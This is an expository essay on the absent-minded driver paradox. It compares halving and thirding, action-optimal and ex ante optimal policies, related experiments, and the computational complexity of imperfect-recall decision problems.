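Thirding counts a trip once for each intersection it reaches, so trips that end at home or at the motel count twice. This gives a different average payoff from counting each trip once, but both averages are correct. Nine average trips earn 12 in total, or 4/3 per trip. If the driver noted the current trip's eventual payoff at every intersection, the fifteen notes would add up to 24, or 8/5 per note.

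Halving keeps the value at 4/3 only if the driver attaches the payoffs to whole histories, because it then just splits each history's probability among the visits, and the parts add up to the original. A driver who takes the halver's 2/3 for the first intersection but still uses the coin's own odds there gets 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9, which is again more than 4/3. With a = 2/3, the formula for revising the plan on the road also gives a reason to switch from p = 2/3 to 5/12. Piccione and Rubinstein could therefore say that the paradox survives under either rule, while Schwarz says that there is "no paradox for halfers". Schwarz's halver uses the strange odds from the last section of the first table, which a halver has to accept to keep the value at 4/3. If the driver is at the first intersection, the chance of continuing is then 1/2, so the trip is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 from there, and the overall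 value is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3.

Grove and Halpern conclude that the expected value calculated partway through a problem with absentmindedness isn't well defined without additional assumptions. Some reasonable assumptions remove the inconsistency, while the assumptions that support Piccione and Rubinstein's numbers also make those numbers unsurprising.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, use a third kind of belief. They assign each point the probability that the agent passes through it at some time, given that the agent reaches the information set. For the driver these probabilities are 1 and 2/3, which add up to 5/3. Halpern and Pass require only that the probabilities of the points where the agent can *first* enter the set add up to 1, and they calculate expected payoffs from those points, so the driver's expected payoff stays at 4/3. However,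 these probabilities don't measure how likely it is that the driver is now at the first exit.

### The forgetful passenger

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) removes the driver's choice from the story. A passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that look alike. The passenger can't control the car or remember whether it has already passed an intersection. At the start, the passenger judges the chance that the car will drive past both to be 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger thinks it is twice as likely to be the first as the second, so the chance becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

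Suppose that at the start, and again at each intersection, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car drives past both intersections. At the start the ticket loses $5 on average, so the passenger will refuse it. At an intersection it seems to gain $3.33 on average, so the passenger will accept it, and knows this from the start.

Aumann and colleagues answer that being at the start is like knowing that one is at the first intersection, where the ticket is a bad buy, though it is a good one at the second. The passenger would like to buy only at the second but can't tell the intersections apart, so the passenger must either buy at both or at neither. Buying at both loses $30 on half of the trips and $60 on a quarter of them, and wins $140 after costs on the remaining quarter, for an average gain of $5. Buying at both is also the best plan for the intersections as judged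 from the start, so the passenger has no reason to regret or revise anything.

A halver in the same position would still put the chance at 1/4 and so expect to lose $5 on the ticket. Judging the ticket by itself, the halver would turn it down and miss the gain.

Aumann and colleagues add an example with ordinary forgetting instead of absentmindedness, in which the probability of a destination is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. In an invented example with the same numbers, three trips are equally likely: one over a bridge, one through a tunnel, and one over the bridge and then through the tunnel. A passenger who reaches the tunnel has forgotten whether there was a bridge. At either the bridge or the tunnel, two equally likely trips remain possible, and one of them is the trip that includes both. Every trip includes at least one of the two, so the passenger is certain to raise the probability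 of the longest trip from 1/3 to 1/2.

Here no path passes through an information set twice, so halvers and thirders agree on 1/2. This weakens the case for halving somewhat. Halving keeps the driver's valuation steady, but it can't do so for everyone with a poor memory, so a predictable change in belief doesn't by itself show that thirding is wrong.

### A belief that depends on the choice

Unlike the passenger's location, which depends on what the car does, the driver's location depends on the driver's own choices. This is why Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that Savage's theory covers the choice at the exit. In that theory, one can set out a decision as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world, and each column must have the same probability in every row. But if the driver's policy changes from p = 2/3 to p = 1/3, the probability of being at the second intersection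 falls from 2/5 to 1/4 under thirding, and from 1/3 to 1/6 under halving.

Including the time in the description of the state doesn't stop the probability from depending on the policy. Piccione and Rubinstein show how to derive thirding from Bayes' theorem in this way. In their left-right example, they start with four equally likely combinations of branch and time, then rule out those in which the player isn't facing a decision. But the player faces a second decision on the right only after continuing at the first, so that combination has probability p/4 in the calculation, which depends on the policy.

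One can build states that satisfy Savage's condition. Suppose that before the trip someone draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each intersection, and the driver continues wherever the number is below p. The numbers don't depend on p, so pairs of them can serve as the columns. The expected payoff of each row is 4p − 3p², as in the driver's calculation at the bar, and the table doesn't use any belief about which intersection the driver is at.

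Both of Piccione and Rubinstein's definitions specify what a driver who already follows p should believe, but not what to believe while considering a different p. In the calculation that led the driver from 2/3 to 1/3, a stayed at 0.6 throughout. Schwarz calls this a mistake, because a driver who would choose 1/3 here would choose it at any intersection, and thirding would then make a equal to 3/4. Whether a should change in this way depends on whether a driver who considers a new p for this intersection should also suppose a new p at the other one.

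## Deciding only for the present intersection

A driver who considers changing only the present move need not revise the belief about location. The driver reaches the second intersection only by continuing at the first, and the present move cannot change whether that has already happened. The belief depends on q, the probability of continuing at the *other* intersection. Under thirding, the driver is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q) and at the second with probability q/(1 + q).

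Continuing from the second intersection leads to the motel, which pays 1. Continuing from the first leads to the second, where the driver then exits with probability 1 − q, for an average payoff of 4 − 3q. Continuing now is therefore worth

[(4 − 3q) + q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q)

Exiting now pays 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth 4q/(1 + q).

| Probability of continuing at the other intersection (q) | Continuing now | Exiting now | Better move |
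|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 2.15 | 1.23 | Continue |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Neither |
| 5/6 | 1.27 | 1.82 | Exit |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Exit |

Exiting and continuing are worth the same only at q = 2/3, where each is worth 8/5, as is any random mix of the two. A driver who made the best plan in the bar and expects to follow it at the other intersection therefore gains nothing by departing from it here. The time-consistent policy, p = 4/9, fails this test because a driver who expects to follow it at the other intersection would rather continue for certain at this one.

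Continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), and 4 − 6q is the slope of the ex ante payoff curve. If the driver raises p slightly in the bar, he raises it at both intersections, so the average payoff changes by the sum of the effects at each one. A driver who uses thirding weights the intersections by how often he reaches them, so on the road he adds up the same two effects. They cancel out at the top of the curve. A general theorem extends this to other problems with absentmindedness.

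The agreement doesn't depend on the driver's particular payoffs. It still holds if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1, although Schwarz mistakenly wrote in 2008 that no policy would then pass the test. With those payoffs, exiting is worth (1 + 4q)/(1 + q), which equals the value of continuing when q = 1/2, and p = 1/2 is also the best plan.

### "Where he isn't"

Piccione and Rubinstein described this way of reasoning, the *modified multiself* approach, in their first paper. It treats the driver as several selves, one for each visit to an intersection, and each self takes the behaviour of the others as given. They presented it as one possible reading of the problem. Aumann and colleagues thought it was the only correct reading, and called a policy that passes its test *action-optimal*.

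Their argument, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, has two parts. At one intersection, the driver can't control the move at the other, "where he isn't", so he must hold q fixed while choosing his present move. He also knows that the same reasoning must apply at both intersections, so his choice must equal q. Only 2/3 meets both conditions. On this view, the driver who switched from 2/3 to 1/3 was wrong to choose for both intersections.

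In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues conclude that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. They still need the planning stage because, they say, an absentminded driver can coordinate his choices at the two intersections only before the trip starts. He chooses q = 2/3 in the bar, and his calculation on the road confirms that he has no reason to depart from it.

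Pierpaolo Battigalli gave the driver slightly more control. In his version, an agent who reconsiders can change the present move and any later moves at information sets that the original plan would never have reached. Suppose the plan is to stay at home, for a payoff of 1, and to turn left if the agent ever goes out. Going out yields 0 after a left turn and 3 after a right turn. An agent who controls only the present move will stay at home, since going out would lead to the left turn. Battigalli's agent can change both moves and get 3. The rationale is that an agent cannot give new instructions to selves who are already acting on the old plan, but can instruct selves that plan would never have reached.

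Piccione and Rubinstein report two of Battigalli's results, that every optimal policy passes his test and that every policy that passes it also passes the modified multiself test. For the driver, Battigalli's test is equivalent to action-optimality, because every plan reaches the only information set. Piccione and Rubinstein think the test suits a team whose members have trouble communicating. Halpern's proposal that the driver reconsiders only on first arrival also preserves p = 2/3, but it changes the driver's belief about location instead of limiting what the driver controls.

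These versions all assume that the information sets divide the decision points into separate groups. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops that assumption and gives an example in which the best plan is not action-optimal.

### Why the halver leaves the plan

The plan remains optimal only under thirding. A halver assigns probability 1 − q/2 to being at the first intersection, which makes continuing worth (1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + q/2 and exiting worth 2q. At the plan's value of q = 2/3, these are 5/3 and 4/3, so a halver who expects to follow the plan at the other intersection will continue with probability 1 at this one.

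Schwarz calculated that exiting and continuing are equally good for the halver when the probability of continuing is q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. A driver who always continued with that probability would average 1.316 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the best plan. The loss is small, but halving and causal reasoning together still don't support the best plan. They make the driver continue too often, because halving gives more weight than thirding does to the first intersection, where continuing is the right move.

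Halving also creates a difficulty with the coin. As the previous section explained, a halver who tosses a coin that lands on "continue" with probability p must think it less likely than p to land that way at the first intersection. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz shows what follows if the driver uses these odds while holding his choice at the other intersection fixed. Schwarz simplifies the payoffs to 1 for getting home and 0 for anything else, so the best plan is to toss a fair coin, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time.

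At an intersection, a halver who expects to be using the fair coin values a toss at 1/4 and continuing without a toss at 3/8. (The post gives 1/2 because it leaves one term at its value for the fair coin.) So the halver decides to continue without tossing. But a driver who always continues never gets home, and once the halver realises this, continuing becomes the worst option. Schwarz finds that the halver would rather not toss any coin, whatever its odds.

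This also makes the balance at 0.743 less stable than it looks. With the driver's original payoffs, exiting and continuing are each worth 1.485 there, but tossing the coin is worth only 1.316. Under halving, a driver who tosses the coin continues from the first intersection 59% of the time and from the second 74% of the time, and would prefer those percentages swapped.

Schwarz's *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) separates the choice between halving and thirding from the choice between causal and evidential decision theory, and finds that the four combinations lead to four different solutions. Action-optimality combines thirding with causal decision theory. Together, they give the driver no reason to abandon his plan once he is on the road, so causal reasoning alone does not explain the result.

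### An indifferent driver

Even a thirder may feel that something is missing. At q = 2/3, exiting, continuing and tossing any coin are all worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason either to follow the plan or to depart from it. Schwarz adds that a driver who knows this also knows they would be just as indifferent at the other intersection, so it is unclear why they should be sure that q is 2/3. If q were 0.66, the driver should continue for certain, and if it were 0.67, they should exit.

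Aumann and colleagues have an answer to this, because their driver made a plan in the bar and can rely on it. But then the driver must remember the plan, and a decision tree doesn't specify whether an agent remembers its plan. Halpern therefore proposed a richer kind of model, which, according to Piccione and Rubinstein, lets one state explicitly what the agent knows about the policy in use.

Schwarz later suggested in *Lost memories and useless coins* that a driver can be in a stable state without having decided to toss a particular coin. Any state in which the driver's expected probability of continuing is 2/3 is stable, including indecision. This follows a tradition in causal decision theory that treats deliberation as a process in which the agent's confidence about its own choice shifts until no option looks better than another. It seems a reasonable account of what the driver may believe,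 but an undecided driver still has to either exit or continue.

A driver without a coin has no action-optimal policy, because exiting is better if q = 1 and continuing is better if q = 0. Allowing only one toss of a fair coin at each intersection doesn't provide one either. As a plan, the fair coin is worth 1.25, more than always continuing or always exiting. But at an intersection, a driver who expects to use the coin values the toss at 5/3 and continuing at 2, so the driver abandons the coin. Once the driver has settled on continuing, exiting looks better.

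Schwarz agrees with Piccione and Rubinstein that dismissing the case without randomising as uninteresting is inadequate, and he adds that a decision theory should also rank suboptimal options. A driver might have to pay for a coin with particular odds, or choose between two coins whose odds are both somewhat off the optimum. In the bar, the driver can value every coin with the formula 4p − 3p², but on the road, action-optimality only tests whether a policy is stable.

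### Why should it happen only once?

Aumann and colleagues thought a driver could control the other intersection only through a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in reply what process leads the driver to believe that a change of mind here is a one-off that gives no evidence about later behaviour, when identical circumstances will come up again. More generally, they asked why a rational person should behave like a set of independent agents.

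A defender of action-optimality can reply that the driver doesn't believe this. The driver expects to reason the same way at both intersections, as the second part of Aumann and colleagues' argument requires. Imagining an exit here while holding the other intersection fixed tests whether a different move now would do better, given what the driver expects there. At q = 2/3, no other move would do better. This is a CDT agent's reply, since it separates what the present choice indicates about the other intersection, which may be a great deal, from what the choice can cause there. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz observes that neither side in the 1997 exchange mentions causal or evidential decision theory. He classes Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation as implicitly evidential because it applies the new p at the next intersection too.

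The reply works well enough for a driver with the right coin. It is less convincing for one with no coin, who left the bar planning to continue at every intersection. The causal calculation favors exiting, but anyone who follows it will exit at the first intersection and get 0. Piccione and Rubinstein's objection is strong here, because the calculation assumes that the driver's choice at the other intersection stays the same, and the driver knows it won't.

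Aumann and colleagues accepted that their two observations fail in some imaginable scenarios. If the driver could, at any intersection, set the car to use a new coin for the rest of the trip, he could control the next intersection by ordinary means, and Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation would suit the situation better. This supports their complaint that the decision tree leaves out something that matters. It also means that action-optimality is correct only on an assumption about the driver's powers, though a natural one for an ordinary car.

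Wei Dai raised a simpler objection when he introduced the problem to LessWrong in 2009. He asked why the driver should not just remember the plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and then carry it out. The calculation made at the bar needs only the payoffs and the layout of the road, which the driver still knows, and it gives an answer with or without a coin. Action-optimality is more complicated, depends on the driver's belief about location, and gives no answer without a coin.

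Wei Dai could find no argument against this solution in Aumann and colleagues' paper, so he guessed at their reasons. He suggested that they may have found the solution too obvious to publish or too alien for people to put into practice, or thought it wrong to ignore the probability of being at the first intersection. He also thought they might not have considered an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory. One commenter on the post defended the simple solution by pointing out that the probability of being at the first intersection depends on how the driver decides, so the driver must decide first and calculate the probability afterwards.

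The more complicated calculation has some merit. If the driver has good reason to think that they won't follow the plan at the other intersection, and that q there is 1/2, recomputing the plan still gives 2/3. That is then worth 16/9, while continuing for certain is worth 2. Recomputing the plan is right only if both instances will carry it out, and Aumann and colleagues doubted that the driver could arrange this from the road. Wei Dai answers this by evaluating the policy for all instances together, as UDT does.

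### Two agents and a draw for first place

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Itzhak Gilboa traces the problem to the decision tree and argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no path meets the same information set twice. He replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Each is equally likely to move first, and the other moves only if the first one continues. Neither agent knows the order or controls the other, and there is no planning stage.

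In this game, thirding follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the other agent continues with probability q. An agent moves first with probability 1/2, and moves second with probability q/2, since the other agent must have continued. An agent who gets to move should therefore give probability 1/(1 + q) to being first. Unlike the driver, Gilboa's agent learns something from having to choose, because on some trips the other agent exits first and this one never moves. The rest of the calculation is the same as for action-optimality. According to Deck and Sarangi, Barton Lipman pointed out in 1997 that the two approaches are equivalent for this reason.

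Each agent moves at most once per trip, so neither has an earlier move to forget and both have perfect recall. In *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), Rapsch shows that Gilboa's version fits a general theory of decision trees in which agents may be poorly informed about chance events outside their control. That work is part of Rapsch's dissertation, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025). Rapsch concludes that the phenomenon of absentmindedness is compatible with the theory, even though no path in the formal description crosses an information set twice.

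The translation changes the problem, however. If the agents continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is

2(p₁ + p₂) − 3p₁p₂

When the two probabilities are equal, the expected payoff is the driver's 4p − 3p², and the only equilibrium in which the agents behave alike is p = 2/3. There are also equilibria in which they behave differently, such as one agent always continuing and the other always exiting. On half of the trips, the agent who continues moves first, and the pair gets home for a payoff of 4. On the other half, the agent who exits moves first, and they get 0. The average is 2, which is 50% more than the driver's 4/3, and neither agent can raise it by changing strategy alone.

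No driver can carry out this arrangement, because it requires a label that differs between the two intersections, like the numbers given to Wei Dai's copies, and the driver has none. Piccione and Rubinstein use this equilibrium to argue that Gilboa's game is not the driver's problem. They also find it hard to believe that anyone on a highway would think in terms of two selves, equally likely to act first, each taking the other as absolutely given. Requiring both agents to reason alike, as Aumann and colleagues do, excludes the unequal equilibria. But then the game matches the driver's situation because of this requirement, not because the agents are independent.

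### Teams and distracted students

Experimenters can run Gilboa's version without making anyone forget anything. Deck and Sarangi describe how Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller did so in 2002. Huck and Müller had remarked that testing absentmindedness directly might require drugging the participants. Instead, they formed teams of two people who received the same payoff and randomly assigned one member to each exit. Both had to decide without knowing which exit was theirs or whether the other had already moved.

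When Huck and Müller paired participants with new partners each time, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both partners randomise, which matches the driver's best plan. When the same two people played together repeatedly, one learned to exit and the other to stay. Partners with a shared history can take different roles, which the driver cannot do, so they can reach the equilibrium worth 2.

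Huck and Müller's results support Gilboa's analysis as an account of teams. They can't show how one forgetful person reasons, because nobody in the experiment had forgotten a decision or wondered whether to change a plan. Deck and Sarangi add that a second person brings in other motives. A participant who exits first takes the decision away from a partner, and there is evidence that people like to let others have a say. The results may therefore understate how much a lone driver would want to exit.

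In Deck and Sarangi's own experiment, each of the 54 students decided for both exits on 15 maps. Although they hardly remembered the maps, they were not choosing at random. On three of the maps, the largest payoff was at the end of the road, so staying both times was best. More than 40% of the students stayed both times on all three, compared with less than 2% expected from random choices.

Four other maps had the largest payoff at the second exit and a best plan that involves randomising. For these maps, as for the driver, the best plan is also action-optimal. The table compares that plan with the time-consistent policy, worked out the same way as the driver's 4/9, and with what the students did.

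| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Chance of exiting, best plan | Chance of exiting, time-consistent policy | Students who took the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 75% | 83% | 69% |

For every map but the third, Deck and Sarangi could reject the hypothesis that students followed the best plan. The time-consistent policy fits the students' choices better than the best plan on the first two maps and worse on the others. Neither explains their behaviour well, because about two thirds to three quarters of the students took the first exit on each map, while the recommended chance of exiting varied widely. The match on the third map may therefore be a coincidence.

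On the first map, about 73% of the students made the same choice both times, compared with the roughly 55% expected if every student had independently exited with probability 65% at each showing. One choice was therefore some evidence about the other, as Piccione and Rubinstein would expect. But the correlation could also arise because some students were generally keener to exit than others, and a CDT agent can accept it without treating the other choice as under its control.

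Comparing the students' plans with their actions is harder still, because the planning phase offered only two options, staying at both exits or exiting at the first. In the timed phase, the students chose separately at each showing, so they could randomise or try to reach the second exit. Some students who departed from their plans may have been using an option that the planning phase did not offer.

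## When a stable choice falls short of the best plan

For the driver with payoffs 0, 4 and 1, the only action-optimal policy is p = 2/3, which is also the best plan. With other payoffs, several policies can be action-optimal, possibly including the worst one available. Both results follow from how the driver's calculation on the road relates to the slope of the payoff curve.

### One visit and every visit

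As p rises, the first driver's ex ante payoff changes at a rate of 4 − 6p. On the road, where he makes 1 + p visits per trip on average, a thirder gains (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) by continuing instead of exiting. So

4 − 6p = (1 + p) × (4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

slope of the ex ante payoff = average number of visits × advantage of continuing on one visit

The planner changes both moves and the driver on the road changes only one, but their results agree because the change in p is small. If p goes up by 0.001, the coin comes out differently on about one visit in a thousand, and at both intersections on at most about one trip in a million. The planner can ignore these double changes and add up the effects of changing one move at a time.

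Tewolde and colleagues state the identity for any tree. If X is an information set and a is one of its actions,

∂U/∂P(a | X) = (average number of visits to X) × (expected payoff of taking a on one visit)

The left side is the rate at which the ex ante payoff changes as the policy makes action a more likely. The right side contains the expected payoff that CDT with thirding assigns. Moving a little probability from action b to action a therefore raises the payoff expected in the bar exactly when a thirder on the road would rather take a than b. Thirding divides by the average number of visits, and the identity multiplies by the same number, so the two cancel. Halving divides instead by the probability of reaching X at all, which doesn't cancel, so the halver has a reason to depart from the plan.

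Piccione and Rubinstein used the same reasoning in 1997 to prove that every ex ante optimal policy is action-optimal. Suppose the best plan sometimes takes action b, although a thirder following the plan would expect a higher payoff from a. Then shifting a little probability from b to a would raise the plan's payoff at the start, so the original plan wasn't the best. Board's counterexample drops the usual assumption about information sets. Board also shows that without this assumption, an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

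A choice of p can be stable without being the best plan. The slope of the payoff is zero at its highest peak, but also at any lower peak and at the bottom of a dip. At p = 0 or p = 1, the slope need not be zero for the choice to be stable, as long as the payoff could rise only if p went below 0 or above 1.

### A driver with three stable policies

Take a second driver, for whom the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0 and the end of the road pays 2. The ex ante payoff is

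U(p) = (1 − p) + 2p²

and its slope is 4p − 1. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection, continuing now is worth 4q/(1 + q) and exiting now is worth 1/(1 + q).

| Probability of continuing at the other intersection (q) | Continuing now | Exiting now | Better move | Ex ante payoff of p = q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Exit | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Neither | 7/8 |
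| 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | Continue | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Continue | 2 |

Three policies are action-optimal: always exiting, always continuing, and continuing with probability 1/4. Only always continuing is the best plan. Continuing with probability 1/4 has the lowest payoff of any policy, yet a driver who follows it would gain nothing by changing one move.

Requiring that small errors correct themselves would rule out p = 1/4 but not p = 0. At p = 1/4, if the driver thinks q is slightly above 1/4 he should continue for certain, and if he thinks it is slightly below he should exit for certain. But a driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection. If he continued, he would reach the second, exit there as usual and get nothing, so he strictly prefers to exit now. His reasoning is faultless given what he expects of himself, yet he gets only half of what he could have had.

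Piccione and Rubinstein's original calculation, in which a new p applies from the present intersection onward, leads this driver to his best plan. At the first intersection he compares the 1 he will get by exiting with the 2 he would get by continuing to the end, and he switches. The calculation recommends always continuing, whatever policy he arrives with. In the original example, the same rule led the driver away from his best plan. The other rule kept that driver on his best plan but can leave this one with a worse plan. The original example alone is therefore not enough to rank the two rules.

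This kind of trap can also arise without absentmindedness. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player makes a choice, forgets it, and then makes another. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that right followed by right pays 2, left followed by left pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. A player whose policy is to go left both times would do worse by changing either move alone. If the player remembered the first move, this policy would fail a check of every decision point, including those it never reaches. After going right, the player would go right again, and would know this when making the first choice. With forgetting, the second move can't depend on the first, so the check no longer rules the policy out. Psy-Kosh's problem has two stable answers for much the same reason.

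### A stable policy that looks better from the road

Aumann and colleagues knew that action-optimal policies could be plural, and gave an example with three intersections that look alike. The first exit pays 7, the second nothing and the third 22, while driving past all three pays 2. The ex ante payoff is

U(p) = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³

The slope, −7 + 44p − 60p², is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2. It is negative at p = 0, so always exiting is also stable.

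| Action-optimal policy (p) | Ex ante payoff | Expected payoff at an intersection, for a thirder following p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, about 7.14 |

The best plan is to take the first exit. But while on the road, a driver who follows p = 1/2 assigns the trip a slightly higher value than one who follows the best plan. Why shouldn't a driver switch to p = 1/2 on reaching an intersection?

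Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver is like players in a game with several equilibria. No player can pick the equilibrium alone, so something outside the game, such as custom or tradition, must determine it. An absentminded driver can settle on one only at the planning stage, where p = 0 is best. A driver who mistakenly chose p = 1/2 in the bar should still carry it out, because changing only the present move at an intersection will not improve on it. A driver who left the bar without a plan will have to think hard about what to do.

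dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on LessWrong, finds this ad hoc. Even separate people facing a game of coordination might well all go for the equilibrium that pays the most. If 50/7 is a sound measure of what p = 1/2 is worth to the driver on the road, then absentmindedness seems a weak excuse for settling for 7. dadadarren concludes that the measure is unsound, because probabilities such as "this is the first intersection" are not valid in the first place.

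The commenter JBlack agreed that the driver should exit but defended the probabilities. The 50/7 is an average over decisions, but the driver is paid per trip. It would be the right figure to maximise if many selfish drivers entered a lottery and each winner decided at one intersection and collected whatever the trip earned.

JBlack gives the example of a road with 1,000 intersections, where the first exit pays $100, the second pays nothing, every later exit pays $101, and the end of the road pays nothing. A driver who exits with a 2% chance at each intersection earns an average of $99.00 per trip, a dollar less than by always taking the first exit. But most of the intersections the driver reaches are past the second exit, where a payoff of $101 is almost certain, so the expected payoff averaged over all the driver's decisions is $100.92.

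The 50/7 arises in the same way as the first driver's 8/5. With p = 1/2, eight trips earn 52 in total on average, or 6.5 each. Those trips pass through 14 intersections. If each trip's payoff is counted once for every intersection on that trip, the total rises to 100, because the trip that pays 22 counts three times, and the average per intersection is 100/14, or 50/7.

JBlack seems to have the better of this exchange, and the driver can keep his self-locating probabilities. The value of 50/7 belongs to a driver who has been following p = 1/2 since the start. One who set out to take the first exit, and who expects to have stuck to that, is certain that he is at the first intersection. From there, following p = 1/2 is worth 6.5, so switching would cost him 0.5. (JBlack also says that p = 1/2 maximises the average over decisions. The maximum is actually near p = 0.495, so a driver who set out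 to maximise that average would end up with a policy that isn't even stable.)

dadadarren has another objection that is harder to shake off. The best plan is always stable, and the driver should always choose it from among the stable policies, whatever its value looks like on the road. The calculation at the intersection then plays no part in the decision. This is right except for a driver who has reason to think that his other instance will depart from the plan.

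### Three kinds of optimum

A policy is a single probability when there is one information set with two actions, and several probabilities when there are more of either. The ex ante payoff is a polynomial in these probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues match the solution concepts to kinds of optimum of that polynomial.

An ex ante optimal policy is a global maximum. An action-optimal policy is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, the standard generalisation of a point with zero slope to problems with constraints. Here the constraints are that probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. At a KKT point, all the actions that the policy uses in an information set have the same slope, and no unused action has a larger one. By the slope identity, a thirder who holds everything else fixed then has no better action. Under a third concept, which lies between these two, a policy is the best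 available in each information set, given what it does in all the others. Tewolde and colleagues show that the policies meeting this condition are the stable policies of EDT with halving.

A single example of theirs separates all three. The player starts in an information set with three actions, left, centre and right, and may meet that set a second time. A further information set offers X and Y. Going left, then right, then X pays 5, going right at once and then choosing Y pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. Writing l, r, x and y for the probabilities of left, right, X and Y, the ex ante payoff is

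U = 5·l·r·x + r·y

| Policy | Ex ante payoff | Action-optimal | Best in each information set, given the other | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Right, Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left or right with probability 1/2 each, X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A player who always goes to the centre gets nothing, and a single departure gains nothing either, because the 5 requires one left and one right. The slope of the payoff is therefore zero in every direction, but the policy is not even a local maximum. If the player moves a small probability ε away from the centre and splits it equally between left and right, the payoff becomes 5ε²/4, which is positive however small ε is. This gain doesn't show up in the slope because it comes entirely from trips on which the player departs twice.

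The policy of going right and choosing Y has a different fault. Each choice is best given the other, so the player can reach 5/4 only by changing both together, and no reasoning confined to one information set will suggest that change.

Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore best in each information set given its choices in the others, and every policy of that kind is action-optimal, but neither converse holds. Jessica Taylor reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for memoryless environments, where an agent's action can depend only on its present observation. In these environments, every policy that UDT selects is also one that CDT would keep under thirding-like beliefs. The corresponding result for finite decision trees follows from the implications above, because UDT chooses an ex ante optimal policy when it evaluates whole policies.

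It also follows that an agent who can randomise freely always has a stable policy, because a polynomial on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. A driver without a coin may have no stable policy.

### How hard each is to find

The driver's problem can be solved with a line of calculus, but larger problems with imperfect recall arise in practice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), which extends the work of Tewolde and colleagues to several players, gives poker as an example. The first programs to beat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified models of the game that left out unimportant parts of the past, which freed computing power to represent the present in more detail.

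With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. Without perfect recall, there is no such guarantee. Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a decision tree with imperfect recall whose ex ante payoff is that polynomial, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

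Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given target payoff is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. It stays NP-hard when the tree is only three moves deep and has a single information set. It is also NP-hard for trees without absentmindedness. For one class of such trees, the proof starts from the problem of finding the best joint policy for a team whose members share one payoff, as in Isbell's organisation.

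Action-optimal policies are easier to look for because, by the slope identity, one can start anywhere and keep moving in the direction that raises the payoff, which is also the direction the agent on the road would like to move. This method stops at a stable policy, though not always a good one. For the driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, any start below p = 1/4 leads to p = 0 and any start above it leads to p = 1. On Aumann and colleagues' road, the method reaches the best plan only from starts below 7/30, so a random start leads to the best plan 23% of the time and otherwise to p = 1/2.

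Trying several starting points and comparing the ex ante payoffs would solve both of these examples. But this method can't solve every case quickly unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any action-optimal policy reaches a given target is also NP-hard.

How much easier it is to find a stable policy than the best plan depends on the precision required. In some problems, every stable policy has irrational probabilities, so a computer can only approximate one. The table combines single-player results from Tewolde and colleagues and *Imperfect-Recall Games*. High precision means the allowed error may shrink exponentially as the tree grows, while modest precision means it shrinks only polynomially.

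| Goal | High precision | Modest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a stable policy for EDT with halving | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find an action-optimal policy | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of actions in each information set. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that repeated local improvement can always solve, in discrete steps for PLS and over a continuous space for CLS. A solution always exists, but reaching it this way may take an extremely large number of steps, and nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest problems in either class. These problems are probably still easier than NP-hard ones. The 2023 paper left the EDT search problem open for trees with absentmindedness, and the 2024 paper settled it.

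When only modest precision is required, finding some stable policy is tractable, but finding the best plan is still hard. This puts a practical limit on Wei Dai's advice to recompute the plan at every intersection, since an agent in a large problem may be unable to compute it even once. A driver with two exits can work out the best plan before leaving the bar, so the difficulty doesn't make an inferior stable policy rational for that driver.

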